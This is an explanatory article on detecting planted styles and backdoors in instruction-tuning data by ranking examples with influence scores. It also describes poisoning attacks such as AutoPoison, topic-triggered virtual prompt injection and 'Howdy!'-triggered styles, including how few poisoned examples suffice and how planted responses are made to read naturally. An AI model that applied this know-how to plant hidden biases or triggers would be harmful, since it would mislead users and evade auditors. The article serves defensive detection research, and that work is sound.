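# Ranking instruction-tuning examples by influence to find a planted style in the training data

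## What is a planted style, and why rank training examples to find it?

Instruction tuning is further training of a language model on pairs of an instruction and a desired response. It turns a model that only continues text into one that answers requests, and the model learns the style of the responses as well as their content. Someone who rewrites some of the responses in, for example, a pirate's voice can therefore make the trained model talk like a pirate. A style introduced this way is a planted style, and the rewritten pairs are the planted examples. One way to look for the planted examples is to give every training example an influence score, which estimates how much that example pushes the model towards a chosen behaviour, and then read the dataset from the highest score down.

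The training itself is cheap. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) made *Alpaca* by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 instruction-response pairs, which OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had generated from 175 human-written ones. The data cost less than $500, and the three-hour training run on eight GPUs cost less than $100. Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which Taori and colleagues attribute to training on text-davinci-003's short outputs.

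In *ALinFiK*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to rewrite about 5,000 Alpaca answers as science fiction to test a method of data valuation (scoring training examples by what they contribute to a model). An ordinary answer to the instruction "Give three tips for staying healthy" would advise the user to eat vegetables, exercise most days and get enough sleep. The rewritten answer recommends a diet of glowing rocks and space fungi, tells the reader to "Float regularly to keep your body weightless", and warns them never to sleep in case of alien attack.

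### Style and content

That last tip deliberately contradicts the ordinary advice, because ChatGPT was also asked for answers that were "impossible, contrary, wrong, and ridiculous". The rewriting therefore changed the content as well as the style. A rewrite of the style alone would have kept the advice and moved it into space, with tips such as stocking up on greens from the hydroponics bay, running a lap of the ship every day, and powering down for eight hours.

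Content, roughly, is what a response asserts or recommends. Style is how the response puts it, and includes wording, tone, format (bullet points, headings, length) and persona. Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, offer a more exact definition, which they developed for choosing training examples with a consistent style. They split response style into linguistic form and instructional surprisal. Linguistic form covers the choices that are mostly independent of meaning, such as function words, sentence structure, punctuation and layout. Instructional surprisal is how unexpected the ideas in a response are, given the instruction. To a question about sorting algorithms, GPT-3.5 Turbo predictably answers with merge sort or quicksort, while a human contributor may propose StoogeSort, a notoriously slow one. One measure of surprisal is perplexity. For a response *y* of *T* tokens (words or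 pieces of words) to an instruction *x*, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big),$$

where *p* is the probability that some reference model assigns to each token. Improbable responses have high perplexity.

The two parts can change separately. Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite human answers from the programming site Stack Exchange while keeping their meaning. The spread in vocabulary variety across answers fell from 24.2 to 8.2, while the spread in perplexity stayed at 0.33. The perplexity spread held steady partly because they discarded rewrites whose surprisal had drifted far from the original, but the result still means that someone can plant a new form without changing the ideas. The science-fiction answers change both parts. Surprisal is also close to what most people would call content, so the definition does not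 clearly separate a strange manner from strange advice.

### Planting with and without a trigger

Some planted styles appear whatever the user asks, while others appear only when the prompt contains a trigger, a word or feature that switches the behaviour on. In Pan and colleagues' data, the instruction in every rewritten example opens with "Howdy!", so the model can learn to write science fiction only when a prompt opens that way. A hidden behaviour of this sort is usually called a backdoor. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) build examples whose triggers range from a rare string to the topic of the prompt. They point out that an evaluator who does not know the trigger never sees the behaviour. A style without a trigger is far easier to notice in conversation, but noticing it does not reveal which training examples put it there.

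In mid-2023, *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* showed that poisoned instruction data could steer what a model says while leaving it otherwise functional. In its method, AutoPoison, the attacker puts a hidden request, such as a demand to mention McDonald's, in front of a clean instruction and sends both to a capable language model. The attacker then stores the reply with the original instruction, leaving out the hidden request. The resulting training example pairs an ordinary question with a fluent answer that mentions McDonald's. With 1% to 10% of the training data poisoned, the tuned models mentioned the brand in unrelated answers. A second version of the attack taught them to decline harmless questions, such as how airplanes fly, and to give plausible reasons.

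AutoPoison uses no trigger. A month later, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, confined the hidden request to a chosen topic. Their model answers questions about Joe Biden as though each one ended with "Describe Joe Biden negatively", and answers other questions normally. Using 52 poisoned examples, 0.1% of the Alpaca data, raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40%. Poisoning examples on the topic was more effective than poisoning random ones. With 520 examples on the topic, 44.5% of the answers were negative, compared with 10.5% when AutoPoison applied the hidden request to 520 randomly chosen instructions.

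Later work needed even fewer examples, though in a much smaller dataset. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) planted a year, an animal, a place or a personal name in the responses for a single task, such as writing a poem from a title. It added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. In the configuration that worked best for each model, 11 of 12 open-weight models included the planted item in more than 70% of their outputs on that task. The average over all configurations was 38.8%. On other tasks the item appeared in about 0.5% of outputs, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point. The planted items are content more than style, so the result is mainly evidence about how small a poisoned share can be and still work.

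*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes this kind of poisoning as having no explicit trigger, because the task itself activates the behaviour and an auditor has no string to insert or remove. Under a broader definition, in which any feature of the prompt can be a trigger, the task is the trigger. Under either definition, an auditor may not know which prompts to try or what to look for in the answers.

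A style can also get into training data without an attacker. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how several generations of its models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" persona had given higher scores to outputs with creature words. That persona accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The tic also became more common in samples without the persona, and OpenAI describes a loop in which model outputs containing the tic go back into fine-tuning data and reinforce it. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing creature words. Finding the examples responsible for an accidental style like this is much the same job as finding those behind a planted one.

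### Why rank?

Suppose a dataset has the proportions of the smaller Biden attack, with 52 planted examples among 52,000. An auditor who reads 1,000 examples at random will see one planted example on average, and has a 36% chance of seeing none. Seeing one is hardly enough to reveal the style, because a single unflattering sentence about a politician is unremarkable. OpenAI says the same about a single "little goblin" in its own case. The auditor needs to see the style repeated, and a small random sample will usually miss the repetition.

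Planted responses can also read naturally. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* reports an average perplexity of 3.90 for the clean responses, 4.86 for those with the brand name and 3.68 for the planted refusals, so the refusals were slightly more predictable than the originals. In *PoisonForge*, the attacker generates up to three versions of each response, and a separate model helps to pick the one that reads most naturally. Quality checks can still help. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate every training pair and dropped those with low scores, which removed most of the poisoned data in most settings, since a response to a hidden request tends to fit the visible instruction a little worse. The filter was less effective when the planted responses favored Biden or took either slant on abortion.

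Searching for a word works when the auditor already knows the word. Even then, the results can mislead. OpenAI found raccoons, trolls and pigeons among the other tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A sarcastic tone or a habit of hedging may have no telltale word to search for.

With a ranking, an auditor can use the same reading time on the highest-scoring examples. If the planted examples score high, the first 1,000 places may hold most of the 52, close enough together for a shared mannerism to stand out. An influence score also estimates what an example does to the model, so an example that looks harmless can in principle still rank near the top. However, the auditor has to specify a behaviour before ranking, usually with sample outputs that display it.

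### How to grade a ranking

Researchers who plant the examples themselves know which ones they are, so they can check how high a method ranks them. The table below shows how a method might rank ten training examples, three of them planted. The last two columns give the precision and recall for an auditor who flags every example down to that row.

| Rank | Example | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
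| 1 | planted | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | clean | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | planted | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | clean | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 | clean | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 6 | planted | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | clean | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 8 | clean | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 9 | clean | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 | clean | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Precision is the fraction of flagged examples that are planted, and recall is the fraction of planted examples that are flagged. If two of three planted examples rank in the top four, an auditor who flags those four gets a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.67.

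Unlike those two numbers, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on where the auditor stops. It is the chance that a randomly chosen planted example outranks a randomly chosen clean one. Three planted and seven clean examples make 21 pairs. The planted example at rank 1 outranks all seven clean ones, the one at rank 3 outranks six, and the one at rank 6 outranks four, so the AUC is 17/21, or 0.81. A random order scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1.

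AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises precision across all levels of recall. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at the rank of each planted example, which here gives (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.50)/3, or 0.72.

AUC and AUPRC weight ranking mistakes differently. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that correcting any one wrongly ordered neighbouring pair raises AUC by the same amount, while AUPRC rises more when the pair is higher in the list. In the table, swapping ranks 2 and 3 would raise AUC to 0.86 and AUPRC to 0.83. Swapping ranks 5 and 6 instead would also raise AUC to 0.86, but AUPRC only to 0.76. An auditor who starts at the top and reads until time runs out has reason to prefer AUPRC. For an auditor who must remove every planted example, the ones far down the list matter more, and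 AUPRC gives them little weight.

Precision also depends on how rare the positives are. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, compare two sets of 20 items in which a classifier catches 60% of the positives and wrongly flags 40% of the negatives. With ten positives its precision is 0.60; with five it is 0.33. McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice of measure should depend on how someone will use the scores, and they reject the rule, often drawn from such cases, that AUPRC is better whenever positives are rare.

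Because planted examples are rare, a method can have a high AUC and still have low precision. Suppose it flags 90% of the 52 planted examples and 1% of the clean ones. Its AUC is at least 0.89, but the auditor gets about 47 planted examples mixed with about 520 clean ones, a precision of 8%. The AUPRC of a random ranking also falls with the planted share, to roughly 0.001 in this dataset, while its AUC stays at 0.5. An AUPRC of 0.3 would therefore be poor for the ten examples in the table but about 300 times the chance level for the dataset's 52,000.

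## How is an influence score computed?

The most direct way to measure the effect of one training example is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the example, retraining the model and comparing the two versions. For a planted style, we compare the two models' losses on a query set, a collection of sample outputs that display the style. The loss on an output is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each token, summed or averaged over the tokens. If the loss rises after the deletion, the deleted example was helping the model to produce the styled outputs.

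Retraining the model without each example in turn is far too expensive for a whole dataset. Repeating Alpaca's short training run for each of its 52,000 examples would occupy eight GPUs for almost 18 years and cost about $5 million. The scores would also be noisy, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and removing one example in 52,000 may well change the model less than a new random seed does. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) points out that this randomness makes scores from retraining highly unstable.

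Influence methods avoid the retraining by estimating the effect from gradients.

### The effect of one training step

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter of the model. It gives the direction and size of the parameter change that most increases the loss on an example, and training steps the opposite way. Write $g_z$ for the gradient on a training example *z*, $g_q$ for the gradient on a query *q*, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. One step on *z* moves the parameters from $\theta$ to

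$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_z .$$

For a small step, the query loss changes by roughly its gradient times the movement:

$$L_q(\theta') \approx L_q(\theta) + g_q \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = L_q(\theta) - \eta\, g_q \cdot g_z .$$

So the fall in the query loss is about $\eta\, g_q \cdot g_z$, the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. Pan and colleagues derive their score from this approximation by dropping the learning rate, which is the same for every example, and averaging the dot product over all the queries. Since the dot product is linear, an auditor can average the query gradients first and then take the dot product of each training example's gradient with that average.

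A two-parameter model illustrates how the scores behave. In this example, the query gradient is (1, 2) and the second parameter mostly affects style, though real parameters do not divide up so neatly. The table gives three training examples and their scores under the dot product and two refinements of it.

| Training example | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine | With inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
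| Styled | (0.5, 1.5) | 3.5 | 0.99 | 3.125 |
| Plain | (2, −0.5) | 1.0 | 0.22 | −0.5 |
| Long plain | (6, 0) | 6.0 | 0.45 | 1.5 |

For the styled example, the dot product is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 3.5. With a learning rate of 0.01, one training step on it would lower the query loss by about 0.035. A step on the long plain example would lower the loss by 0.06, so that example ranks first, although its gradient is zero in the style parameter. It ranks first because its gradient in the other parameter is large and has the same sign as the query's.

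A real training run has thousands of steps, and the gradients change along the way. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a method for choosing instruction-tuning data that suits a target task, starts from an earlier approach called TracIn, which adds up the dot products at checkpoints saved during training, each weighted by the learning rate at the time. Pan and colleagues use a single early checkpoint because they want to value data before most of the training happens. They argue that an example's gradient keeps almost the same direction throughout training. In their test on the Pythia models, whose developers published many intermediate checkpoints, the cosine similarity between an example's gradients at consecutive checkpoints was close to 1 by step 50,000. This doesn't establish that the direction stays nearly the same throughout training, since many small changes in direction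 can add up to a large one. That limitation matters less to an auditor who has the finished model and can compute the gradients on it.

The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but most instruction tuning uses Adam, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second, so a parameter whose gradients are usually large moves less than its raw gradient suggests. Xia and colleagues therefore replace $g_z$ with the update Adam would make after seeing *z*, and leave $g_q$ unchanged.

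### Large gradients and cosine similarity

Cosine similarity removes the advantage of a large gradient by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors:

$$\cos(g_q, g_z) = \frac{g_q \cdot g_z}{\lVert g_q \rVert\, \lVert g_z \rVert} .$$

The styled example now scores 0.99 because its gradient points in almost the same direction as the query's. The long plain example drops to 0.45.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduces TrackStar, a method for tracing a model's outputs to its pretraining data, and reports that without this normalisation the search often returns long, irrelevant examples with large gradients. Xia and colleagues found the opposite bias in instruction tuning, where plain dot products strongly favoured short examples. They average the loss over the tokens of a response, and the averaged gradient tends to shrink as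 the response gets longer, presumably because the token gradients partly cancel out. Summing the loss over tokens would tend to favour long examples instead. Either bias could distort a search for a planted style, because rewriting an answer in a new style often changes its length.

Cosine similarity has a drawback too, because it compares the directions of gradients but ignores their lengths. If the styled example's gradient were a hundred times smaller, its cosine would still be 0.99, although a training step on it would hardly change the model. Examples that the model has already learned well can have gradients this small. An auditor who wants to know how much an example changes the model therefore needs the gradient's length as well.

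### What the Hessian corrects

Neither score so far accounts for the rest of the dataset. If thousands of other examples hold a parameter in place, deleting one example that pushes on it will change it very little. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, measures this resistance. Where it is large, the loss curves steeply and the parameters are hard to move.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the correction into modern machine learning from robust statistics. Their argument starts from a model at the minimum of its average training loss over *n* examples, where the average gradient is zero. Giving example *z* a small extra weight $\epsilon$ adds $\epsilon\, g_z$ to that gradient. If the loss around the minimum is approximately a bowl with curvature *H*, the new minimum lies at a distance of $-\epsilon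 H^{-1} g_z$ from the old one. Deleting *z* is the same as setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the query loss should rise by about

$$\frac{1}{n}\, g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z .$$

The influence score is usually this expression without the 1/*n*. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front, so their most helpful examples have the most negative scores.

In the worked example, let *H* be a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, so the first parameter is four times as hard to move as the second. Multiplying the query gradient by $H^{-1}$ turns (1, 2) into (0.25, 2), and the dot products of that vector with the three training gradients are 3.125, −0.5 and 1.5. The long plain example loses three quarters of its score because its gradient lies entirely along the first parameter. The plain example's score goes from slightly positive to negative because, once the first parameter counts for less, the example's slight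 push against the style outweighs the rest of its gradient.

Koh and Liang found the same kind of reversal in a classifier trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, but many of those training images turned out to be harmful when they included it. They also compared influence predictions with the results of retraining a linear classifier of ten digits, and the two agreed closely.

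A language model does not meet the conditions of the derivation. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that developers rarely train neural networks all the way to a minimum, and that the loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions. A flat direction leaves *H* without an inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of *H* and uses $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$ in place of $H^{-1}$.

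The choice of $\lambda$ can affect the ranking, because as $\lambda$ grows, differences in curvature matter less and the ranking returns to that of the dot product. In the worked example, the long plain example regains first place once $\lambda$ exceeds 2.6. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) set $\lambda$ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer, which here would be 0.25 and would keep the styled example first. That paper, the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters, checked its scores against the proximal Bregman response function instead of leave-one-out retraining. Roughly, this function gives the change that would follow from changing an example's weight and continuing to train, with a penalty for moving far from the current model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) also identifies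 it as what influence functions actually approximate in neural networks.

An influence score can correct for both curvature and gradient size. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* divides the score by a norm of the training gradient so that large gradients do not dominate. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which scores harmful fine-tuning examples, uses cosine similarity at the final checkpoint.

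### Approximating the curvature

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would take up roughly 200 exabytes, so every practical method replaces it with something smaller.

One common simplification ignores the interactions between layers. Another estimates the curvature from first derivatives alone, by averaging $g_i g_i^\top$ over the training examples. EK-FAC, the method in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, further approximates each layer's curvature with two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. It then adjusts the result to better fit the observed gradients.

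Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, avoid building any such matrix. Within a layer, the exact calculation averages the products $g_i g_i^\top$ and then inverts the damped average. DataInf inverts first and averages afterwards:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1} .$$

Each matrix on the right comes from a single example, and a standard identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, gives its inverse directly. With the sign convention used here, the layer's score becomes

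$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(g_q\cdot g_z - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(g_q\cdot g_i)(g_i\cdot g_z)}{\lambda + \lVert g_i\rVert^2}\Big) .$$

This score is the plain dot product minus a term that is large when other training examples resemble both the query and *z*. The formula needs only dot products, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters in a layer, whereas for exact inversion it grows with the cube of that number.

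The two sides of the approximation can differ substantially. If we treat the three gradients in the table as the whole training set, estimate the curvature from them and set $\lambda$ to 1, the exact scores are 1.68 for the styled example, −0.40 for the plain one and 0.45 for the long plain one. DataInf gives 2.49, 0.00 and 2.29. The order is the same, but the styled example's lead over the long plain one shrinks from 1.23 to 0.20.

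Kwon and colleagues prove that the bound on DataInf's error grows with the square of the layer's size. They therefore recommend DataInf for LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, so each "layer" has few parameters. On RoBERTa-large, a model small enough for the exact calculation, DataInf's scores correlated better with the exact scores than plain dot products or an older iterative method did. The correlation generally fell as the added matrices got larger, as expected from the theory.

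Some methods leave the curvature out. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) omit it in *Influcoder* because estimates of the inverse Hessian can be unstable. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), who filter fine-tuning data for safety in *Follow the Gradient*, argue that they need only a ranking, not calibrated scores. But omitting the correction can also change the ranking, as it does in the worked example, because the correction differs from one training example to the next. Adding a curvature estimate also improved TrackStar's results after normalisation, though normalisation mattered more.

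### Making the gradients small enough to keep

Computing a gradient for every training example takes about as much work as one pass of training over the data. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) estimate in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that this often costs more than $1 million for pretraining data. The cost is modest for a dataset like Alpaca, but the gradients are hard to store. At two bytes per number, one full gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB, so gradients for Alpaca's 52,000 examples take over 700 TB. If the gradients aren't stored, the auditor has to compute them all again for each new query set.

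LESS shrinks each example's gradient in two ways. It computes the gradient only for the matrices that LoRA adds, which for Llama-2-7B are less than 2% of the size of the model. Before computing gradients, it trains these matrices for four epochs on a random 5% of the data. Finally, it compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection, so the gradients of all 52,000 examples would fit in less than 1 GB per checkpoint.

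Random projection replaces a long vector with a few random combinations of its entries, and it preserves dot products on average. In the two-parameter example, we can project each vector down to a single number by randomly choosing whether to add the second entry to the first or subtract it, with the same choice for every vector. With a plus sign, the query (1, 2) becomes 3, the styled example becomes 2, and their product is 6. With a minus sign, both become −1 and the product is 1. The average of 6 and 1 is 3.5, the correct dot product. A single projection can still be far from the correct value. The long plain example, for instance, scores 18 with the plus sign and −6 with the minus sign. Using thousands of projected numbers averages out most of that noise.

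*Token-wise Influential Training Data Retrieval for Large Language Models* (Lin, Long and colleagues, 2024) introduces RapidIn, which does nearly the same thing with full gradients. RapidIn shuffles a gradient's entries, flips their signs at random and adds them up in groups, which shrinks the gradient by a factor of more than 200,000. It compresses each new query's gradient the same way, so the search needs only dot products between short vectors.

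For a large model, even the table of random numbers that defines an ordinary projection can be too big. Choe and colleagues' method, LoGra, avoids this by using the structure of a layer's gradient. For each token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product of two vectors, the layer's input and the error signal passed back to its output. An outer product multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. LoGra projects the two vectors separately and then takes the outer product of the results, so it never has to build the full gradient matrix.

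For example, in a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the gradient has almost 17 million entries. Shrinking each vector to 64 numbers leaves a 64 × 64 matrix, or 4,096 entries. The two projections together need about half a million random numbers, while a direct projection to the same size would need 69 billion. For a whole 8-billion-parameter model, Choe and colleagues estimate that the projection matrices take up about 1 GB, compared with 128 TB for direct projection. In a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a billion tokens of data, LoGra processed up to 6,500 times as much data per second as EK-FAC.

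A large dataset can still make the stored matrices unwieldy. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, found that LoGra spent 96% of its query time loading gradients from disk. Their method approximates each projected matrix by the outer product of just two vectors, *u* and *v*, which is a rank-one approximation. A 32 × 32 matrix then takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The dot product of two such matrices is simply

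$$(u_q \cdot u_z)(v_q \cdot v_z),$$

so the matrices never need rebuilding. LoRIF also estimates curvature only along the directions in which the training gradients vary most.

With 1,000 queries and 233,000 training examples, LoGra took 211 seconds. Rank-one storage cut that to 11 seconds, and the simpler curvature estimate cut it to 7. The approximation loses some detail but frees space for a larger projection, and Li and colleagues found that, for a given amount of storage, the larger projection more than made up for the loss. They ran the method on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) later proposed compressing each stored number to one bit.

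Reddy and colleagues also reduce the computation needed for the gradients. They use LoRIF's rank-one storage, omit its curvature estimate, and calculate gradients only for the last four blocks of the model. The backward pass, normally the slowest part, can then stop near the top of the network. In a test on mathematics problems, this saved about 92% of the time. They needed about an hour on eight H100 GPUs to process 939,343 examples. The mathematics test does not show whether the last four blocks are enough for a style.

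### Training a small encoder to imitate the scores

A different way to save work is to compute true scores for a sample of the data and train a small text model to predict the rest. Pan and colleagues' ALinFiK does this in four steps:

1. It draws 5,000 of the roughly 57,000 training examples at random.
2. It scores them by gradient dot product against the query set, using RapidIn's compression.
3. It labels the top 10% of the sample as valuable and the others as not, and trains BERT, a text encoder with 110 million parameters, to tell them apart.
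4. It runs BERT over the whole dataset and uses the predicted probability of "valuable" as the score.

Pan and colleagues report that ALinFiK took 12 minutes and used 1.8 GB of GPU memory. On a model with half a billion parameters, RapidIn took 6.3 hours and LoGra 118.7 hours. This comparison probably overstates ALinFiK's advantage. They also report 1.8 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model, whose weights alone take 16 GB at two bytes each, so the memory figure cannot include the gradient calculations in step 2. The running time may leave them out too.

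The third step also suits their dataset particularly well because about 9% of its examples are planted, so a good score could fill the top tenth of the sample mostly with planted examples. If only 52 of 52,000 were planted, a sample of 5,000 would contain about five. At least 99% of the 500 "valuable" examples would then be clean, and BERT would mostly learn whatever else those examples had in common.

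Influcoder trains an encoder to turn each text into a vector, so that the cosine between two texts' vectors matches the cosine between their LoRA gradients. One part of the training objective rewards agreement across a whole batch, and another gives extra weight to the examples with the highest scores. Kachler and colleagues also fill part of each batch with high-influence examples, because most training examples have little to do with any given query. The trained encoder scored text 18 times faster than LoGra with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 35 times faster than LoGra with the 4-billion-parameter target model. With set-up time included, Influcoder became faster than LoGra on the smaller model after 25,000 examples.

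The encoder's accuracy fell sharply on kinds of data missing from its training sample. A planted style may be one of those kinds if the sample contains no planted examples. An encoder also takes only the text as input, so it will tend to give similar scores to two examples that read alike, even if the language model has already learned one and not the other.

### Shapley values

Leave-one-out scores can miss redundant examples, and computing the scores faster does not fix this. If either of two planted examples is enough to teach the model the style, deleting one has no effect because the other remains, so both score zero. Planted examples in a real dataset are likely to be redundant in this way, since dozens or thousands of them teach the same style.

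The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, handles redundancy by asking what an example adds to every possible subset of the others. For a dataset *D* of *N* examples, and a utility *U*(*S*) that measures how well a model trained on the subset *S* does, the value of *z* is

$$\phi_z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\binom{N-1}{k-1}^{-1}\sum_{\substack{S\subseteq D\setminus\{z\}\\ |S|=k-1}}\big[U(S\cup\{z\})-U(S)\big] .$$

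The formula averages the contribution of *z* over subsets of each size, then averages over the sizes. Let *U* be 1 if the model has the style and 0 if not. Each of the two interchangeable examples adds 1 to the empty set and nothing to a set that contains the other, so each gets a value of one half. The values of all the examples always add up to the total utility gained.

An exact calculation would require training a model on every subset, which is even less feasible than leave-one-out retraining. Wang and colleagues' In-Run Data Shapley instead divides the credit within each training step, measuring how much each example in the step's small batch contributed to the change in loss on a validation set. If the step is small enough for the linear approximation to hold, the contributions add up, and each example's Shapley value is the learning rate times a gradient dot product. The total over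 a run is therefore the same kind of sum that TracIn uses. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) derives the corresponding formula for Adam, with the update direction in place of the raw training gradient.

Wang and colleagues measured the error of the linear approximation on GPT-2 and found it was generally under 10% for a single step. With enough GPU memory, scoring added almost nothing to training time. However, an auditor who receives only a finished model would have to repeat the training run to use the method.

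The simplification also loses most of the advantages of Shapley values. Within a step, two identical examples each get full credit, as if the other were absent. Redundancy can still affect scores across steps, because the gradient on styled outputs tends to shrink once the model has learned the style, so later planted examples get less credit. A second-order version includes interactions within the batch but requires an extra backward pass.

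### Styled queries and clean queries

All these scores depend on the query set, which an auditor can choose in two ways. Planted examples should rank near the top if the queries are outputs in the planted style. If the queries are ordinary, trusted answers, planted examples may fall to the bottom, because training on them makes ordinary answers less likely.

In the worked example, suppose the gradient on a set of clean answers is (2, −1). The dot products are −0.5 for the styled example, 4.5 for the plain one and 12 for the long plain one. The styled example ranks last and has the only negative dot product. It also ranks last by cosine similarity, at −0.14, and by the score with the Hessian, at −1.25.

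An auditor can use clean queries without knowing what the style is, but many examples other than the planted ones also score low against them. Wang and colleagues computed in-run values for the Pile, a pretraining corpus that had already been through several rounds of curation, and found that about 16% of it had negative values. Much of that was noisy text. If a similar share of a 52,000-example dataset scored negative, the auditor would have to find the 52 planted examples among more than 8,000.

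A planted example may not score low. If it keeps the original advice, it still teaches the model correct content, which can raise its score against clean answers even while the style lowers it. If the model has learned to use the style only after the trigger "Howdy!", a planted example that opens with it may hardly affect ordinary prompts, so its score could be close to zero, in the middle of the ranking. Queries that contain both the trigger and the style avoid this problem, but the auditor has to find both first.

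## Do the rankings find planted examples?

In most published tests, influence rankings place planted examples near the top much more often than chance would. But most of those tests made the search easy, because the query set came from the same source as the planted examples and shared a conspicuous word or format with them. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found much weaker results, including on some data where an earlier test had found near-perfect rankings.

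### The Howdy!Alpaca test

The most direct test of a planted style uses Pan and colleagues' science-fiction data, which they call Howdy!Alpaca. It adds the 5,000 planted examples, which open with "Howdy!", to Alpaca's 52,000. They used each method to score all 57,000 training examples against 100 queries like the planted examples, then counted how many of its 5,000 highest-scoring examples were planted.

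They compared three gradient methods with random selection and with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a text by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. Because they kept as many examples as they had planted, precision and recall are equal. A random selection of 5,000 examples should contain about 439 planted ones, and the last column of the table shows each count divided by 439.

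| Method | Models | Planted examples in the top 5,000 | Precision and recall | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 439 | 9% | 1.0 |
| BM25 | none | 575 | 12% | 1.3 |
| LoGra | one, 0.5 billion parameters | 3,512 | 70% | 8.0 |
| RapidIn | three, 0.5 to 2 billion | 2,967–3,272 | 59–65% | 6.8–7.5 |
| ALinFiK | four, 0.5 to 8 billion | 3,035–3,753 | 61–75% | 6.9–8.6 |

A perfect ranking would reach 11.4 times chance. Well over half of the examples in these selections were science fiction, so an auditor reading them would be very unlikely to miss the style. However, between 1,247 and 2,033 planted examples fell outside the top 5,000, so the rankings were much better at revealing the style than at finding every planted example.

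The differences between the gradient methods are small. ALinFiK found more planted examples than RapidIn on all three models that both could handle, but on Gemma2-2B the gap was only 68 examples. That gap may be noise, because Pan and colleagues also report ALinFiK counts for two other models in a separate study of sample sizes, and these differ from the main results by 79 and 150 at the same sample size.

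The methods differed much more in the computing resources they needed. On a GPU with 48 GB of memory, RapidIn took 22.7 hours for Gemma2-2B and ran out of memory on Llama3.1-8B. LoGra stored 159 GB of data for the smallest model and ran out of memory on all the others. Only ALinFiK scored the data for Llama3.1-8B.

Pan and colleagues then trained models on each selection and used a GPT model to judge whether the answers to 100 new "Howdy!" prompts contained science fiction. After six epochs (passes through the data), models trained on the gradient-based selections wrote science fiction in 87% to 95% of their answers, but never when "Howdy!" was removed from the prompts. Models trained on the random and BM25 selections had not written any by that point, and took 35 and 33 epochs, respectively, to reach 90%.

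The counts of planted examples mostly explain these hit rates. Thirty-five passes over 439 planted examples give the model about 15,000 exposures to the style, and 33 passes over BM25's 575 give about 19,000. Six passes over ALinFiK's selections give between 18,000 and 23,000. The models all needed roughly the same number of exposures, so the retraining adds little evidence that the methods chose especially influential planted examples.

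### What the test leaves open

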